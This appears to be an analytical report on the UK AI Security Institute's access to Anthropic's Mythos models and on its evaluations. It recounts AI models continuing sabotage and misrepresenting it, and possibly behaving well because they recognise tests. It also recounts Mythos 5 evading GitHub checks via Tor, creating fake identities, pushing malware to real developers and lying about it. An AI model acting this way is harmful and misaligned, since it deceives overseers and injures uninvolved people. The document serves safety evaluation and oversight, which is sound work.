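| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 9 November, to vetted partners | Not publicly known |

The Financial Times first reported that Anthropic had not given the UK's AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1 before its release. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* adds that comparable American organisations did get access. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) covers what happened next. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked two companies for a US review before the institute's tests, and traced the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped the request.

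Some of these claims are better supported than others. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model. The account of the White House's request comes from two unnamed officials, an American who explained it to Politico and a Briton who confirmed Politico's account to Bloomberg. The Telegraph is the only source for the reversal. Neither President Trump's representatives nor the companies had replied to Reuters when The Straits Times carried the news.

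Nobody has published the date of the request, so it is unclear whether Anthropic was following it on 1 September. Politico reported that the company appeared to have agreed to the request. Anthropic's announcement described Mythos 5.1 as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and promised to work with the government on widening access, but did not mention AISI.

The 17 days between the two news reports are therefore only a rough measure of the interruption. AISI had been without Mythos 5.1 since its launch, 40 days before the reported reversal. It eventually got the model, as shown by a study it published on 23 October, which includes hundreds of runs of Mythos 5.1 with the cyber filters off and the model's full reasoning visible. The study was part of a joint investigation with Anthropic, so the company may have supplied the model for that purpose, before or after the policy changed.

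Anthropic launched Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, four weeks after the reported reversal (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, contributed a report on the model's capabilities, according to the contents list in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). There appears to be no public statement from AISI, Anthropic or either government about whether AISI tested the model before the launch, so it is unclear whether the old arrangement is back.

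### The reasons each side gave

The American official told Politico that the United States wanted to secure its own systems before developers shared new models with partners. The official said developers should let US agencies go first "because they're American companies", and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

This is a better reason for making customers wait than for making testers wait. Withholding a model from a few dozen researchers in London makes a power company in Ohio safer only if those researchers would otherwise lose control of it. That could happen, and AISI's accounts are more dangerous than ordinary ones because developers let it switch off their filters. A thief who got into one would have a better hacking tool than any member of the public. AISI also works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and an American official might not want another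 government to learn which flaws a model can find before US agencies have patched their own systems. No official has publicly made either argument.

The claim that this was always the policy is hard to reconcile with AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, unless US agencies finished first and left some time before the launch. The June executive order lets the US government have a model for up to 30 days. If the developer launches the day after that period ends, AISI gets no access before release if the government uses all 30 days, but could have ten days if the government finishes in 20. Ten days would be useful, since AISI got past Fable 5's safeguards within days.

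British ministers avoided a quarrel. The Cabinet Office told ITPro that AISI still worked closely with Anthropic, pointed to the Astra tests, and said that no country could tackle these risks alone. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that people inside AISI and the wider civil service were privately concerned. Officials told the Financial Times they feared American developers might turn protectionist.

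People outside government disagreed about what the episode meant for AISI. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, called it a "worrying precedent" and noted that AISI has more overall capacity than its American counterpart, CAISI. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute expected more such episodes. He argued that Washington treats its lead in AI as a security asset and can see a British-led network of institutes that depends on early access to American models as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. He called any British strategy that relied on AISI for more than two more years "unserious".

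Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, concluded that testing should be compulsory, because an institute that has to wait for volunteers "has no teeth". A British law could require tests before a model goes on sale in Britain, but it would do little about Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was offering only to American organisations.

### AISI's tests of Mythos Preview

The loss from excluding AISI depends on what its tests normally add. The best-documented example is its spring 2026 testing of Mythos Preview, which covered hacking and the sabotage of safety research.

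AISI tested hacking ability with two exercises. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of expert-level challenges. No model could complete any challenge at that level before April 2025. The other exercise was the 32-step attack on a simulated company network that AISI and CAISI later used to test Kimi K3. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten attempts, and it averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16.

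The model failed on a second simulated network, which includes industrial control equipment. It got stuck in the office systems, so the failure is weak evidence of whether it could attack the machinery. As with Kimi K3, the results apply only to small, poorly defended networks, and only once somebody has given the model a way in. Performance was still rising when each attempt hit its limit of 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, so an attacker with more money might get further.

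In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. It finished the first network in six of ten attempts and the industrial one in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

These tests gave outsiders a measurement from a body that does not sell the model. They show a real jump in Mythos Preview's ability to complete an attack, though they don't answer Schneier's doubt about whether it finds flaws better than other models. AISI also uses such tests to estimate how quickly the length of cyber tasks that models can complete is doubling. In November 2025 it estimated that the length doubled every eight months, and by February every 4.7 months, according to The Decoder. At the first rate, tasks become almost three times as long in a year, and at the second, almost six times. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat even the faster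 trend. Governments need estimates like these to decide whether a three-month delay is worth anything.

In its second set of tests, AISI examined whether a model working inside an AI company would undermine AI safety research. AISI built 297 scenarios, varying the purpose of the research, the method, and whether the results would threaten the model's continued operation. It ran them on pre-release versions of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, and on two earlier models. AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* found no case in which a model started sabotage unprompted.

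AISI then gave the models a partly completed task in which another AI had already begun a sabotage attempt. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4%, Opus 4.6 3%, and Opus 4.7 never. When the earlier record contained reasoning about sabotage and the model continued, Mythos Preview presented its work as innocent, contrary to its own reasoning, in 65% of cases. The figure was 5% to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and AISI did not know why.

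The second test is somewhat artificial because a model would rarely take over sabotage that another model had started, although this could happen when several models share a project. The zero in the first test has a more serious weakness, because every model could reliably distinguish the scenarios from real work when AISI asked. The models may therefore have behaved well because they recognised that they were being tested.

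### Which findings changed something

Most of AISI's published findings have had no known effect on the model they describe. Anthropic had already restricted Mythos Preview when AISI published its hacking results, and neither has reported any change resulting from those results or from the sabotage tests. AISI did find that the newest models almost never refused to help with safety research, whereas earlier models often had. It has not said whether its earlier complaints contributed to the improvement.

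The clearest repairs came with GPT-5.6, when OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks that AISI reported before the launch. Fable 5's filters trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). AISI got past them before the launch, but no one has described a repair made in response. Amazon's minor bypass, by contrast, led to a shutdown and a new classifier. AISI seems to have had the more powerful attack, but it had no authority to delay a launch, and nobody with that authority acted on its result.

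AISI's findings can also change a developer's view of its own risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as "low rather than very low", and attributes the change to recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, one of which happened at AISI.

### What happened between 25 and 28 July

To compare two simulated networks, AISI ran a capture-the-flag challenge 122 times with seven models, on isolated virtual machines that had access to the open internet. The developers' cyber filters were off. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through the Tor network. Within an hour, staff had stopped the runs and isolated the machines. AISI's *Incident Report*, published a week later, records 19 unsanctioned actions in ten runs, all directed at real people or organisations.

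Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in 44 runs combined.

The worst run began when Mythos 5 mistook two unconnected software developers for part of the exercise. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* describes what it did next:

1. It used Tor to get past GitHub's sign-up checks and opened several fake accounts.
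2. It offered one developer's project a bug fix with malware hidden inside.
3. It posed as an independent reviewer to vouch for the code, and emailed the developers to press them to accept it.
4. When another user called the code malicious, it denied this, swapped in a different malicious version, and claimed to have corrected an accident.

The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm. But it says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided, and that this depended on somebody being alert. In a separate run, Mythos 5 published the login details of its own GitHub account so that other copies working on the same challenge could use the account, and later copies did.

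AISI accepts part of the blame. It had not told the models to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the model to conclude that the challenge had no solution within the rules. Nobody was watching the runs live. AISI also admits that it had judged open internet access acceptable for weaker models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. It had some warning, because a week before the incident it had reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

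Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, was surprised that AISI had not limited network access, and found the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising" given that AISI had also removed the filters. He is right about why the attacks reached real people, but the faulty prompts do not fully explain why the model attempted them, because it sometimes behaved the same way when it had everything it needed to solve the challenge as intended.

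AISI's conditions were also closer to real use than they may seem. Although the public never gets Mythos 5 without filters, Anthropic's vetted partners get it with fewer filters than Fable 5 has. They use it for long security tasks on machines that may well be online.

### The October replay

In AISI's follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested what would have made the model stop. On a long task, the software periodically replaces the model's record of its work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They then let the model continue, with another AI system simulating the internet's replies so that nothing reached the real internet.

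With all 16 statements in place, Mythos 5 kept attacking in every run. But when the researchers stopped and asked it about the attack, it mostly answered that the attack was out of bounds and would hurt a real person. They then added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

The model's reasons for treating the maintainer as fictional were poor. In 90% of its answers it cited the project's settings file for an AI coding assistant, which shows only that the maintainer uses one. The researchers catalogued 15 kinds of bad argument, all of which supported the conclusion that let the model carry on. They call this motivated reasoning, and suspect that training had rewarded models for finishing tasks more than for drawing sound conclusions. They could not check this because they had no information about how Anthropic trained the model.

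A second experiment put eight models through 100 invented hacking challenges, each with an unrelated third party that the model could choose to attack.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code to the third party | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
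| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The zero for GPT-5.5 is less reassuring than the one for Opus 5.5, because GPT-5.5 mostly held back when it found no workable route. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, since three-quarters of its runs ended early at the length limit. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that its tools were returning invented results. It may behave better when it takes the target to be real, but that is only weakly reassuring, because in AISI's incident Mythos 5 also described its targets as simulated when they were real.

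The rate fell from 60% for Mythos 5 to a single run in 300 for Mythos 5.1, but Järviniemi and colleagues decline to call this a great success for Anthropic's training. Mythos 5 mentioned that its alignment might be being tested in only 2% of runs. The newer Claude models did so far more often, and a model that recognises such a test may behave well only because it is being tested. AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether training or test recognition explains the fall, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The timing doesn't help to settle the question, as Mythos 5.1 came out four weeks after AISI disclosed the incident, which left little time to retrain a model in response.

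Anthropic first said that the incident called for a broader conversation about how to evaluate capable agents safely, as quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). By October, it was calling the model's use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also notes that open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests.

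### What the incident implies for allied access

The July incident provides a fair argument for keeping powerful models in their home country. AISI is among the most capable testers in the world, yet one of its models attacked third parties for up to three days before anybody noticed. Each additional organisation with a lightly guarded model is another place where this can happen.

But American companies have had similar incidents under their own arrangements. Anthropic disclosed three on 30 July, five days before AISI's report, and later a fourth. Anthropic reports that all four occurred in tests built by a single outside partner, where a misconfiguration gave the model internet access although it had been told it had none. In one of them, according to Forkast, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded. No one has found as large a real-world effect in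 AISI's case. Järviniemi and colleagues also cite incidents involving models from OpenAI, Meta and Google. Withholding Mythos 5.1 from British testers would not have prevented any of these incidents. Network limits and live monitoring might have prevented most of them, and a developer can require both from testers of any nationality as a condition of access.

AISI now has to justify internet access for each test, is adding monitoring that can block an agent while it works, and has searched about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour.

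Forkast reports that two days after the disclosure, US Representative Ted Lieu said AISI's findings had made it more urgent to pass the AI Kill Switch Act, which he is co-sponsoring, by the end of the year.

### Whether two testers find more than one

AISI's budget is about eight times CAISI's, so Washington would be relying on the smaller institute if it had only CAISI. AISI published about 40 blog posts between February and late October 2026, on subjects from jailbreaks to the monitoring systems inside AI companies, while CAISI has stopped publishing its research. CAISI still does a good deal of work that isn't public, and it can work with the National Security Agency.

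A second tester finds new faults only to the extent that its search differs from the first's. Two institutes that each find half of a model's serious faults will together find three-quarters of them if their searches are independent. If they run the same tests in the same way, the second institute confirms the first's results but finds nothing new.

Tests of GPT-5.6 are the best evidence that the searches differ. AISI found universal jailbreaks every time it looked, although OpenAI, four private firms and CAISI were also testing the model. CAISI's results are secret, so outsiders can't tell how many of those jailbreaks it had also found. The two institutes have mostly agreed on Chinese models, where both have published results, and this is a useful check on CAISI, the less neutral of the two.

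The October study suggests a further reason for a second tester. Anthropic and AISI looked at the same transcripts and agreed on what Mythos 5 had done, but AISI was more sceptical about why the next model did better. A company about to sell that model has a reason to prefer the flattering explanation. Anthropic and AISI have also given the transcripts to METR for independent review.

A second round of tests takes time and staff from the developer, and it adds accounts that somebody could steal. These drawbacks are small for a model that will reach millions of users. They are larger for one like Mythos 5.1, which only a limited set of organisations can use, although that model also has the fewest filters.

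### Sharing results with Germany and Australia

In their first agreement, signed in April 2024, the British and American institutes promised to run joint tests, exchange staff, and share research and access to models. They jointly examined an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that November and OpenAI's o1 in December, both before deployment. They were still working together in July 2026, two months before the White House's request, when they jointly tested Kimi K3, although this was a Chinese model that Moonshot was about to publish anyway.

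AISI's newer agreements offer less. In May 2026 it agreed with the Australian AI Safety Institute to collaborate on good practice in evaluation and to share research findings. On 30 June, the day the Commerce Department withdrew its order against Anthropic, Britain and Germany published a joint statement on understanding and managing the risks of advanced AI. Both countries had seen that month how easily access could end, but talks on the statement probably began earlier, since an agreement of this kind takes longer than 18 days to negotiate. In July a wider network of institutes met in Seoul to work on common methods.

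Sharing results suits allies that have no prospect of early access. Australia can learn from AISI that Mythos Preview can take over a weakly defended company network, and warn its own companies the same day, without having access to the model. Testing methods are even easier to share. AISI has given away its testing software since 2024, so a laboratory in Berlin can run it on any open-weight model without permission.

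The arrangement is fragile for closed models because everyone who relies on AISI's results depends on its access. While AISI lacked access to Mythos 5.1, it had no results of its own on that model to give the Australian or German governments. A developer may also show AISI information that AISI is not allowed to share. In the July investigation, only a small number of researchers at AISI and Anthropic could read the full transcripts, and others got versions with sensitive details removed. An Australian official deciding whether a hospital should use a model would usually have to trust AISI's conclusion without seeing all the evidence.
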